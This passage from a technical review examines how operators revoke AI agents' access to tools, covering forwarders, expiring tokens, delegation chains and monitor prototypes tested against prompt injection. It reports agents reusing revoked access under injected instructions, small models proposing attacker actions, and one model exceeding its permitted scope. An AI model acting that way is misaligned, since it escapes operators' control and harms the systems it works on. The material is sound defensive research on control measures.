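That kind of responsibility works less well for agents. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) edited *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a report for a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops digital identity standards. The report points out that the prospect of punishment doesn't deter an agent, so responsibility has to lead back to whoever gave it the task. The operator should therefore record who runs each agent next to its name.

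The operator's log will also have gaps. The forwarder checks the switch before it writes an entry, so it doesn't log refused calls. Goblins also undoes all changes from a turn that ends in an unhandled error, including the log entry for the failed call. If the operator wants to know what an agent tried to do after she cut it off, she has to record attempts separately.

The original program calls its target directly. Goblins allows direct calls only within one vat, so the forwarder has to run in the same vat as the repository. This also avoids a race between checking the switch and relaying the call, because both happen in a single turn.

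OCapN is "still pre-specification", according to its own page, and Spritely Institute's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* presents three draft specifications. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, the blogger serefayar suggests giving each agent its own vat, but warns of a steep learning curve, immature tools and little adoption. An operator whose repository service doesn't support OCapN can build the same forwarder with ordinary web requests, as long as the agents have no other route to the service.

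### When the forwarder's host is unreachable

If the forwarder's machine crashes or the agents lose their connection to it, their calls can't reach the repository. Goblins lets a program send a message to the result of a call before that result exists, so the fixer might ask for a branch and, without waiting, tell the branch to save a file. If the promise for the branch breaks, the message to save the file fails too. This is safe because no calls get through, but it also stops legitimate work.

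A lost connection is more dangerous when it cuts off the operator but not the agents, because her revocation order never arrives and the forwarder keeps relaying calls. She can guard against this with a lease, a grant that ends unless someone renews it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes leases as the classic way to limit a grant in time. For example, her console could send a renewal every 20 seconds, and the forwarder could refuse all calls after 60 seconds without one. The agents would then lose access within a minute if her connection broke, but also if her console crashed.

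Disconnecting an agent doesn't revoke its access. According to the Spritely Institute's manual, Goblins can save a reference in a form that a program can later restore. Cap'n Proto can similarly restore capabilities after a disconnection. The operator should therefore save references only to the forwarder, never to the repository. She also has to save the value of `revoked`, because if the forwarder's machine restarts with `revoked = false`, the fixer can reconnect and carry on.

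An agent's machine can also become a forwarder unintentionally. In simpler implementations of Cap'n Proto's protocol, a machine can't connect two others directly to each other, so if the coding agent passes its reference to a reviewer on another machine, the coding agent's machine has to relay the reviewer's calls. The reviewer then loses access when the coding agent's machine goes down. This isn't a reliable kill switch, because fuller implementations can connect the reviewer's machine directly to the one hosting the referenced object.

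### Why a signed token is harder to revoke

A signed token contains its own terms. An issuer, such as the company's login server, writes down who may do what and until when, and signs the text with a private key. The repository checks the signature with the matching public key, which it can store in advance. If it checks nothing else, its decision depends on three things:

accept = V(token, public key, current time).

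When the operator revokes access, the token and the key don't change, so the repository keeps accepting the token until it expires, unless the repository is notified of the revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes revocation as "extremely hard or even impossible" when a service checks tokens entirely offline.

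In an example from the Accenture Labs proposal, a user gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a token for planning a holiday with a budget of $5,000. Atlas signs a narrower token for Skyway, an agent that can reserve flights for up to $1,500. The user can revoke Atlas's token as an "emergency stop". An airline will then refuse Skyway's booking if it traces Skyway's token back to Atlas's and checks whether Atlas's is still valid, but it will accept the booking if it checks only the signatures.

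Atlas can sign Skyway's token without contacting the user or an issuer, so both may be unaware it exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation down such delegation chains a "largely unsolved" problem.

OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to their data without sharing a password, has had a revocation procedure since 2013. As Zagidulin and Caballero explain, the user or the application sends a request to the authorization server, which issues the tokens, to cancel one. Some OAuth tokens are random strings, so the repository has to check with the authorization server what they allow, and the next check will reveal a cancellation. Other tokens contain signed terms, and a repository that checks these locally will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. The standard also doesn't require the server to cancel tokens that sub-agents obtained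 in exchange for the original. The operator's screen may therefore correctly show a token as revoked while agents are still using the access it gave them.

### Short lifetimes and renewal

One remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a lifetime of about five minutes. When a token expires, the agent asks for a new one, and the issuer refuses if the operator has revoked its access.

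Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent makes two calls per second and the operator revokes its access just after a renewal. With r calls per second and a lifetime of L seconds, the number of calls that can still go through is up to

r × L = 2 × 300 = 600.

If she revokes at a random moment, the average is 300 calls. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, has no revocation checks in its first version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. At the same rate, an agent could make 7,200 calls in an hour.

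The forwarder in the earlier timeline relayed its last call 45 milliseconds after the operator sent her order. An agent making two calls per second averages 0.09 calls in that time, so a call would get through in only about one revocation in eleven. Even if the order took a second to arrive, the agent would make two more calls instead of 600. Calls already running at the repository can finish under either method.

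Delegation can extend the time that access lasts after the operator decides to revoke it. Suppose the coding agent signs a new five-minute token for the fixer just before its own expires, and the fixer then does the same for the tester. If the repository checked only the last token in the chain, the tester could keep its access for almost 15 minutes after the operator's decision. Zagidulin and Caballero describe several systems that prevent this by rejecting any token that expires later than the one it came from.

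Shorter lifetimes require more renewals. In the DIF article *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville estimates that a company with 100 employees might start 3,000 agents a day. If they all ran at once with five-minute tokens, the issuer would handle ten renewals per second. Ten-second tokens would reduce the exposure to 20 calls per agent but require 300 renewals per second. If the issuer went down, all the agents would also stop soon afterwards.

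A token can also limit the number of calls, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends because agents act quickly. A limit of 50 would reduce the exposure from 600 calls to 50, but only if the services share a count. If eight servers accept the token and each counts separately, the agent can make 400 calls.

### Lists and notifications

An issuer can publish a list of revoked tokens for services to download regularly. In a compact version, each token has a position in a row of bits, and the issuer revokes the token by changing its bit. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes. If a service downloads the list once a minute, an agent making two calls per second can get up to 120 calls through after its token is revoked.

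KYA-OS, one of the systems in Zagidulin and Caballero's survey, uses such lists for every delegation in a chain. The service checks the tokens in order from the root and stops at the first revoked one, so revoking the coding agent's token also cuts off the tester. If the service can't obtain a list, it treats the token as revoked. This is the right default for a kill switch, although it lets anyone who can block the list stop legitimate work.

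Instead of waiting for services to download a list, the issuer can send them a notice. The Shared Signals standard provides for this. But a notice can get stuck on the way. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) demonstrated this on 16 machines. They set up eight gateways, which checked calls to a file store and a database, and two receivers, which each passed notices on to four gateways. They then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways and ended a user's session.

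Both receivers confirmed the notice and stored it. The four gateways behind the blocked connection still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and every one of those calls changed a file or the database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the experiment on new machines. With the connection intact, no calls got through. An operator therefore needs confirmation from every gateway, not only from the receivers. The experiment doesn't measure how often notices get stuck in practice, because the researchers caused the fault and chose how to divide the calls.

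A receiver can also poll, which means requesting new notices from the issuer. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a gateway allowed calls until its receiver polled, then refused them. Polling can't recover a notice that the receiver has already confirmed, because the issuer treats it as delivered.

### Asking before every call

A service can also check with the issuer each time an agent presents a token. Revocation then takes effect about as quickly as with a forwarder, because the issuer's answer can go out of date only between its check and the call. Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra network request is acceptable in most cases because network access is now common.

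Checking the token with the issuer on every call puts much more load on the issuer than renewing short-lived tokens does. If the 3,000 agents each made two calls per second, the issuer would get 6,000 queries per second, compared with ten renewals per second for five-minute tokens. If each service reused an answer for 30 seconds, the load could fall to 100 queries per second, but an agent could make up to 60 more calls after revocation. Services also have to decide whether to accept a token when the issuer doesn't answer. If they do, an attacker could get around a revocation by overloading the issuer.

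Because the operator may have revoked the coding agent's token, the service needs to check that token as well as the tester's. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore propose that every token refer to its parent, so that the service can check each one up to the root. Anyone who delegated access can then revoke it along with all access derived from it, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. If each query takes 50 milliseconds, checking the three tokens in the tester's chain one after another takes 150 milliseconds.

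A type of token called a zCap avoids these queries because the service keeps the record of revocations. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, anyone in the chain can send a revocation directly to the service, which then refuses that token and everything derived from it. This can be as fast as using a forwarder. It suits an operator whose agents use one repository, but if her agents use 20 services, she has to contact all 20.

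### Cryptographic accumulators

An accumulator condenses the set of valid tokens into one number, which the issuer publishes. Each token comes with a second number, its witness, which proves that it belongs to the set. A simplified example with three tokens shows how this works:

1. The issuer assigns the prime numbers 3, 5 and 7 to the tokens of the reviewer, the fixer and the tester. It publishes 2¹⁰⁵, since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105.
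2. Each witness leaves out the token's own prime. The fixer's prime is 5, so its witness is 2²¹.
3. The repository raises the witness to the power of the token's prime. Since (2²¹)⁵ = 2¹⁰⁵, it accepts the fixer's token.
4. To revoke that token, the issuer publishes 2²¹ in place of 2¹⁰⁵. The fixer's witness still produces 2¹⁰⁵, which no longer matches.

Real accumulators keep only the remainder after division by a very large number. This keeps the published number short and makes it practically impossible for the fixer to calculate a new witness.

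The other agents also need new witnesses after the change. The reviewer's has to change from 2³⁵ to 2⁷. The repository also has to fetch the latest published number, because with an old one it would still accept the fixer's token. Subramanian and Sengupta concede that the cryptography is complex to manage. It seems hard to justify for a single company when a list for a million tokens takes up only 125 kilobytes.

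All these remedies need a connection at some point, as Zagidulin and Caballero found for revocation in every system they compared. If the operator can't reach a service, and the service accepts tokens whose status it can't check, the token's expiry is the only limit left.

### Keeping the token away from the agent

When a service accepts only signed tokens, the operator can still keep the token hidden from the fixer by placing it behind a forwarder on her own side. When she revokes the fixer's access, the forwarder stops using the token at once, so the time left before the token expires matters only if someone has stolen it.

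Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar component, a wallet that runs as a separate program and holds an agent's credentials. It is mainly meant to prevent malicious instructions from making the agent reveal those credentials, but an operator could add an off switch. The switch doesn't work for an agent at another company that needs its own token, because that agent's calls don't go through the operator's forwarder.

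### Disabling an account

An operator can also disable the account an agent uses. If the repository checks the account before every call, this takes effect about as fast as switching off a forwarder. If it checks the account only at login and then accepts a signed token, the agent keeps its access until the token expires.

Disabling a shared account locks out everyone who uses it. Deville adds that the operator can't tell which agent misbehaved, because a service's records show every agent running under an employee's account as that employee.

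Separate accounts would solve this, but Zagidulin and Caballero doubt that companies can manage them for agents that exist for only a few seconds. A sub-agent with its own account would also keep its access after the operator disabled the coding agent's account.

### Do agents need identities too?

A capability grants access based on what the caller holds, whereas an account uses the caller's identity. Drawing on interviews with members of DIF's working group on AI agents, Deville argues that object capabilities alone aren't enough.

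One reason is that nobody can predict everything an agent will need. Nicola Gallo, a co-chair of the group, gives the example of an agent that books a rental car to match a flight, then has to cancel the car when the flight becomes unavailable. Nobody could have granted permission in advance to cancel that particular booking, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. Gallo adds that recovering from failures takes more than a fixed set of capabilities.

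Another co-chair, Dmitri Zagidulin, describes a "patchwork problem", in which an agent gets read access from one source and write access from another, then combines them in a way neither source intended. Deville also wants people to be able to find out who built an agent and who it is acting for.

Capability advocates have a good answer to the car example, because a service can create a capability when the need arises. In Goblins, creating a blog post also creates an object for editing that post. A rental service could likewise return a booking that the agent can cancel. In Deville's similar solution, the service issues a credential for cancelling that one booking, and only the agent that made the booking can use it. This restriction protects against theft of the credential, but if the agent crashed, its replacement couldn't cancel the booking.

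Advocates also argue that attribution doesn't require access based on identity. The Spritely Institute gets attribution from logged forwarders. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest that each delegator could answer for the agent it delegated to, so an auditor can follow the chain one step at a time.

They also warn that relying on identity leads to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own access to do something its caller has no right to do. Deville describes an example from Alan Karp, in which Alice asks a backup service to copy her file to a location that belongs to someone else. The service has permission to write there, so it overwrites the other person's data. With capabilities, Alice would have to supply a reference to the location, and she doesn't have one.

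The patchwork problem, where an agent combines authority from two sources, is harder to solve. But knowing the agent's identity wouldn't solve it either unless the two sources compared their records. The problem matters less for revocation, since either source can break the combination by withdrawing the authority it granted.

The two sides partly agree. The DIF report, which Zagidulin co-edited and Karp contributed to, concludes that signed capabilities are the only viable basis for passing authority between agents, but that they need supporting identity and policy systems. For a kill switch, identity mainly helps the operator work out whose access to revoke.

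The table below compares the methods at the illustrative rate of two calls per second. The delays don't include calls already running at the service.

| Method | Delay after the decision | When a connection fails | Load | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | Usually well under a second; rarely more than one call | Agents can't make calls. If only the operator is cut off, access continues until a deadline or lease ends. | Relays every call | Everyone whose access runs through that forwarder |
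| Five-minute token, checked offline | Up to 5 minutes; up to 600 calls | The token works until it expires, but agents can't renew it without the issuer | One renewal per agent every 5 minutes | The holder, and agents below it if their tokens can't outlast its own |
| Token with a status query on every call | Usually well under a second; rarely more than one call | The service has to refuse the call or accept it unchecked | One query per call, or one per token in the chain | The holder, and agents below it if the service checks every parent |
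| Disabled account | Until the next account check or the token's expiry | Depends on whether the service accepts calls without an account check | One lookup per call or per login | Everyone who shares the account, but not sub-agents with their own |

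## What have tests with AI agents shown?

Several research prototypes from 2026 place an off switch between AI agents and their tools, in a central monitor that checks each tool call against its own records before letting it through. The most direct test of revocation is in *Lingering Authority*, for which Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents. The title refers to access that an agent keeps after the part of the task that needed it has ended.

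### Temporary access to one file

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, a coding agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and make the corresponding change in `src/serialization.py`. Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract that lets it use the API file and its test from the beginning, lets it request the serialization file later, and forbids it from using some packaging notes. The contract also lists the events that end temporary access.

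The run goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
2. The agent requests the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates one handle for reading the file and another for writing to it. A handle is a label such as `g0001:r1`. The access it represents is recorded in PORTICO's own table.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
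4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes both handles from the options it shows the model.
5. The agent presents one of the old handles again, and PORTICO refuses.

The file's name and text may remain in the model's context after step 4 because PORTICO, like a membrane, can't revoke knowledge.

If the model writes that it has finished the subtask, PORTICO records the statement but doesn't act on it. Only trusted events can close a grant: the result of a test that PORTICO launched, a signal from the software coordinating the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event. The model reads files that may contain malicious instructions, so an attacker may have influenced anything it writes. If the model's statements could extend a grant, an attacker could keep the access open with one sentence hidden in a file. If a grant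 closed only when the model reported that the work was finished, the agent could keep its access by never reporting it.

An agent can still influence some trusted events. For example, if access lasts until the tests pass, an agent that leaves a test failing keeps its access. The contract in the example therefore also ends access when the workflow moves to its next phase. An operator could also add a deadline.

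### The same grants without revocation

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same times but never revoked it. In ten runs, the agent received temporary access to a file, used it, and tried to read the file again after the grant should have ended. Both versions completed all ten tasks. PORTICO blocked all ten late reads, while the version without revocation allowed them all.

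A second test replaced the model with six fixed sequences of calls. Each sequence obtained permission to write to a file, used it once, and tried to write again after the grant had closed. PORTICO let through none of the six late writes, while the other version let through all six. A third test used a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which received a malicious instruction to reuse its old access. Two of the six cases involved writing files, two involved changing the settings or history of a code repository, and two involved contacting an outside server. PORTICO again let through none of the six, and the other version let through all of them.

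These results are so clear-cut because the system used for comparison never removes access, so it naturally allows reuse. The tests show that PORTICO's switch works and that, in these tasks, it didn't interfere with the work before the grant closed. They don't show how often an agent would reuse old access in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro says the cases with live effects are not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

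Access that nobody has misused is still worth counting, because an attacker who gained influence over the agent could use it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that tests should examine both what the agent did and what unauthorized effects the system still makes possible. By that standard, the version without revocation failed even if no agent would have chosen to read the file again.

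PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests, so they couldn't reveal a race between checking a handle and carrying out the call. Santos-Grueiro notes that a version handling several requests at once would have to check each handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

### Hiding options from the model

After an operator switches off a forwarder, the agent still holds it and may keep trying to use it. PORTICO removes closed handles from the model's options, which might discourage these attempts. To test this, Santos-Grueiro built a version that showed the model a broad set of possible actions but enforced the same rules when the model tried to act.

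Over 20 runs of four tasks, the model proposed 84 forbidden actions with the broad set of options and 67 with PORTICO's narrower one, but neither version let any through. The whole difference came from runs in which the agent failed its task. In eight other tasks, the broad set led to fewer blocked proposals than the narrow one (39 versus 48). Santos-Grueiro therefore draws no general conclusion about what a model should see.

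For a kill switch, the number of forbidden proposals that get through matters much more than the number blocked. In the same 20 runs, for example, another version combined the broad set of options with looser rules. It completed all 20 tasks, while the two stricter versions completed five each. It refused the old handles but let through ten other forbidden actions because its rules were too coarse to detect them.

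### What tighter access costs

Santos-Grueiro also tested PORTICO on larger sets of tasks, again with Qwen3-Coder 30B. One set had 17 scenarios in which forbidden files and actions were easy for the agent to reach. A second set had 37 repair tasks, which often required more access than the agent had at the start. The agent attempted each task five times.

| Setup | Forbidden effects in the 17 scenarios | Repair tasks completed |
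|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 82% | 97% |
| Sandbox restricting files, network and processes | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, initial access only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

The last two rows are a good argument for revocable access. With only a narrow initial grant, the agent couldn't finish most repairs. Temporary grants let it finish most of the rest, so an operator can start with little access and add more when the agent needs it.

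The zeros mostly show that PORTICO follows its contract, because the contract also defines which effects count as forbidden. In a separate check, Santos-Grueiro listed the wrong file in a contract as one the agent could request, and PORTICO granted access to it. The stale-write tests avoid this circularity because a separate file that PORTICO never reads determines their scores.

The advantage also disappeared on real software. Santos-Grueiro wrote 14 contracts for eight open-source Python projects, including Flask and Requests. All six setups, including the one with full access, completed every task without a forbidden effect. These tasks show that PORTICO can work with real projects, but they provide no evidence that it improved safety.

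In a supplementary test on the same projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version without revocation completed all 42. Sometimes the grant closed before the agent had finished, and either the contract offered no way to renew it or the agent didn't request a renewal. An operator who loses about a quarter of her agents' work this way may be tempted to make grants last longer, which would weaken the protection.

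More capable models were tested on only three tasks each. Under PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one, and none caused a forbidden effect. With full access, GPT-5.5 went beyond the permitted scope in two of its three tasks. Three tasks per model are too few to tell whether more capable models attempt more actions that the switch must block.

All these results depend on every call passing through PORTICO. Command shells make this difficult, because one line of text can read files, change them and contact a server. PORTICO tries to identify the files and addresses a command would affect. If it can't, it refuses the command or asks for approval.

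### Checking every link in a chain

PORTICO's tests involved one agent with no sub-agents. AgentCap, whose small tests of narrow grants were described at the start, also covers delegation. When the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token for it. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

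Besides checking the token's signature, the gateway looks in its current records to see whether the token is still in force and has calls left. AgentCap therefore works like a service that looks up a token's status on every call, and it avoids the long revocation delays of tokens that services check offline.

An agent can sign a narrower token for a sub-agent. Let b be the number of calls a token allows, e its expiry time and d the number of further delegations it permits. The new token must name the same action and resource, and it must satisfy

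b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Suppose the fixer has delegated to the tester. When the tester makes a call, the gateway checks each token in the chain, from the tester's back to the original. It checks the signature, the limits and whether the token is still in force, and never reuses earlier results. So if the fixer's token is no longer valid, the tester's next call fails. *AgentCap* reports a typical checking time of 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels. Checks that had to contact distant servers would take longer.

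The rule on b limits each sub-agent separately, so together they can exceed the parent agent's limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates that permission to two sub-agents, which each buy one. To prevent this, the gateway has to count purchases for the whole chain. A forwarder with a counter does so automatically if both sub-agents' calls go through it.

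AgentCap can also revoke access without an operator. It gives each agent a trust score t, which starts at 0.8. After a suspicious call the score falls to 0.7t, and after a normal call it rises to t + 0.01(1 − t). Calls that the gate refuses count as suspicious. From the starting score, three suspicious calls in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second call and all its access after the third. Across the 23 settings that the researchers tried, including the default, agents lost all access after one to ten suspicious calls.

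By this formula, an agent needs about 79 normal calls to recover from one suspicious call. An agent that misbehaved only once in every 80 calls would therefore never lose its access. An attacker could also shut down a useful agent by tricking it into making three calls that the gate refuses. The score may detect an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but an operator still needs her own switch to stop an agent after a single serious act.

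The main evaluation used two public collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
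| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

This is good evidence that a gate outside the model can stop many injected actions. It provides little evidence about revocation, because nobody tested withdrawing an agent's access partway through a task. AgentCap's five small scenarios don't isolate revocation either, although some of its 593 software tests cover it.

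The researchers ran each setting only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary. They also wrote the access policies themselves, although they finalized them before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because a policy didn't protect an important value, such as a recipient's name, or didn't mark a source as untrusted. Others only required the model to write a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

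### When a cancelled task leaves a worker behind

*DelegateGuard* includes a more direct test of revocation with sub-agents. Its monitor records every grant and the grant it came from, and revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. In the test, someone cancels the main agent's task, and a sub-agent still waiting in a queue then tries to send its result to a destination it had permission to use. A fixed list of allowed destinations allowed this in all five workflows, because the destination was still on the list. *DelegateGuard* reports that its monitor refused all five attempts.

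The researchers deliberately made the original grant too broad by adding an outside web address, as someone might do for convenience, and repeated their 45 attacks. Thirty succeeded, but the monitor still blocked the 15 that relied on revoked access. The most useful finding for operators is that revocation worked even though the original grant was too broad, because that is when they are most likely to need it.

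The test covers only cancellations that happen before the sub-agent makes its call. As with PORTICO, the result follows largely from the monitor's rules, so it confirms that the program implements them.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that change their plans after an error. In its scripted tests, an agent's permission expired, was revoked or was otherwise changed after an earlier approval. A system that relied on the earlier approval let through all 112 final operations. A system that checked again before each sensitive operation refused all 112, but allowed all 16 legitimate recoveries in which the permission remained valid. The tests ran locally and did not cover revocation across a large network.

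### Why the model shouldn't keep the records

Telling a model that its access has ended may not make it stop. In DelegateGuard's tests, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. Both are small open models, much weaker than current leading ones, so the rates may not carry over. But even a model that generally follows instructions can fail to comply, because it can easily lose track of who still has access.

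*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of histories in which the agents started with the same access, but the same revocation called for opposite decisions. For example, if the operator revokes the fixer's access, the tester should keep its own only if it has a route to the repository that doesn't depend on the fixer. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both decisions right.

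GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history and none when given a short summary. It could not have solved any from the summary, because the two histories in each pair had identical summaries but opposite right answers. In practice, agents often summarise earlier work to save space, and a summary can record who has access now without recording why.

Letting models keep their own notes helped only partly. Qwen and Gemma models updated a short record as grants and revocations arrived. The Qwen model then solved 57 of 96 pairs, and the Gemma model solved 61. When they were given an exact record instead, they solved 94 and 88. The exact record would have fit in the same space, so the models had lost or garbled information that they had room to keep.

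Choi and colleagues also compared a monitor that only advises with one that can block actions. A Qwen model attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 runs with each monitor. All eight took effect with the advisory monitor and none with the blocking monitor, although the model's decisions were no better. An off switch therefore has to block the call itself, whether or not the model has understood the order to stop.

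### Central monitors and forwarders

A central monitor and a forwarder both sit between the agent and the target. With either one, the agent still holds something after revocation, but it no longer works. They differ mainly in where the switch is and what information about a call they require.

| System | What the agent holds | Where the switch is | What revocation cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic forwarder | A reference to the forwarder | In the forwarder, under the control of whoever holds the revoker | Everyone whose access runs through that forwarder |
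| PORTICO | A handle for one file or other resource | In the monitor's table, which trusted events can change | That one grant, while the rest of the task continues |
| AgentCap | A signed token for one agent and session | In the gateway's records | The holder and any agents whose tokens derive from its token |
| DelegateGuard | An identifier for an entry in the monitor's table | In the same table | The grant and everything derived from it |

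PORTICO and DelegateGuard use central tables, which makes them closer to Redell's sealed capabilities than to his caretaker. AgentCap puts the terms in the token, but the gateway decides whether the token is still valid.

Because DelegateGuard keeps the switches in one place, the operator needn't rely on her agents to make a forwarder for each sub-agent and hand over the revoker. An agent can't delegate without creating an entry in the monitor's table, so each sub-agent automatically has its own switch. The monitor also records who received each grant and refuses an agent that presents someone else's identifier, whereas a forwarder works for anyone who gets hold of it.

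The price is that the monitor has to understand much more. A forwarder can relay any request without knowing what it means. PORTICO needs a catalogue of what every tool can do, and DelegateGuard relies on labels that tell it how sensitive each piece of data is. A mistake in the catalogue or the labels can let a harmful call through even if the switch itself works perfectly. A monitor also has to store enough history to predict the effect of any future revocation. Choi and colleagues show that with unrestricted delegation this takes about

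r × N² bits,

where N is the number of agents and r the number of separate permissions. For 3,000 agents and one permission, that is only about 1.1 megabytes, so storage isn't a serious objection. Forwarders need no such table because the references between them already determine who loses access.

The protection credited to tokens or handles can come from the monitor's records. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested CapLease, a system that prevents an agent from repeating an action, such as a payment, when the agent doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. A plain ledger on the server gave the same protection. A forwarder likewise depends on the value of its switch, wherever the operator stores it.

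A central monitor is also a single point of failure. PORTICO, AgentCap and DelegateGuard all assume that attackers can't alter the monitor or get around it. If that assumption fails, every switch may fail at once. Everyone also has to accept the monitor's owner, which is harder when agents from different companies work together. AgentCap leaves delegation between independently run agents to future work. With forwarders, any company can put one in front of its own service without asking the others.

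An operator can combine the two designs by putting the monitor behind a forwarder and giving her agents only the forwarder. The monitor can then handle temporary grants and narrow restrictions during normal work. If she stops trusting the monitor's policy, or can't tell which grant caused a problem, she can use the forwarder's revoker to cut off every agent without relying on the monitor's catalogue, labels or records.

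## What can still happen after revocation?

Once the operator has switched off the forwarder and the last running call has ended, the agents can no longer use it to act on the repository. They still have the text they read, and their changes remain in the repository. They may also have left instructions with other services, some of which could take effect days later.

The table sorts what can remain after revocation in the repository example. A webhook is a message that one service automatically sends to another when something happens, such as new code arriving.

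| What remains | Example | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copied data | The reviewer has the text of `login.py` | Replace any passwords or keys in the text |
| Committed effect | The fixer has merged its code or sent an email | Repair the damage, if a repair exists |
| Queued job | A build is waiting for a free machine | Remove the job, or have the build server refuse it |
| Timer | A job merges new code every night | Delete the timer |
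| Webhook | Every change to the main branch starts a deployment | Delete the webhook |
| Reservation | A hosting company is holding a server for the agent | Cancel the reservation before anyone confirms it |
| Derived credential | The fixer has created a new access key for the repository | Cancel the key at the service that issued it |

Queued jobs, timers, webhooks, reservations and derived credentials can cause new effects without another call through the forwarder. The operator can stop them one by one only if she knows about them. Otherwise she depends on each service to check before acting whether the original grant is still in force.

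### Data the agents have already read

The operator can't take back text, but she can find out how much of it the agents have. On the issue tracker of Tahoe-LAFS, the file system that Stefan and Mitchell attacked, warner (2009), in *one-shot distributed revocable forwarding slots*, proposed a way to give someone a file and withdraw the gift until the recipient claims it. Alice splits the secret into N encrypted pieces, any k of which are enough to recover it, and stores each piece on a different server. When Bob reads a piece, the server marks it as opened. To withdraw the gift, Alice has to erase the pieces on

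N − k + 1

servers, which leaves Bob one piece short. With ten servers and k = 3, she needs to reach eight of them. If Bob has already opened any pieces, she learns that she is too late.

Another participant saw no practical use for the idea and pointed out that Bob could avoid the marks if he controlled k of the servers. The ticket's status was still "new" in 2011. But warner noted that the problem would be nearly trivial if Alice could always be online, and an operator with a logged forwarder meets that condition. The operator's log shows which files the agents have received, but not who they have shared the contents with.

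Data can also keep causing effects after the agent that produced it loses access. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in a smart-home service. A planning agent wrote a schedule, an assistant read it and sent commands to a desk lamp, and a separate agent controlled two other devices. The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. When nobody intervened, an average of 13 more wrong lamp commands went through. Blocking the schedule at its source left that average at 13, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands but also stopped the separate agent's ten correct ones.

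The same could happen in the repository. If the fixer has commented that a change is safe to release, the release agent may act on that comment long after the operator has revoked the fixer's access. Clearing the queues wouldn't prevent this. In seven other workflows that Zhan and colleagues ran, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable effects by the time of the alert, and the other 75 would have come from work that hadn't started yet.

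The Airlock system records which agent has read what. After an alert, it traces the bad data forward and blocks the actions that the data could influence. In a smart-home test, it blocked all the wrong lamp commands and allowed the ten correct ones, but the assistant still gave users wrong answers because the bad entry remained in its memory. The method also depends on its records arriving promptly. In a stress test with 63 agents, they arrived tens of seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had wrong effects after the alert.

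### What an acknowledged cancellation means

An operator who revokes an agent's access will usually try to cancel its tasks too. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Its Tasks extension lets a server answer a slow request with a task, whose status the agent's software checks from time to time. If that software asks to cancel the task, the server sends an empty acknowledgement, but cancellation is "cooperative", so the task may still end as completed or failed.

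Similarly, the documentation for the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to give one another tasks, describes cancellation as an attempt whose "success is not guaranteed", according to Zhan and colleagues. A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually.

This design is sensible because no server can guarantee that it will stop a payment it has already sent to the bank. But it means an acknowledgement confirms only that the server received the operator's request.

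In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation in six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model so that only the framework could affect the result. In at least one setup in every framework, a tool's effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. The outcome could depend on how the tool ran, which an operator would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written as asynchronous code stopped when its task did, while a tool running in a separate thread carried on.

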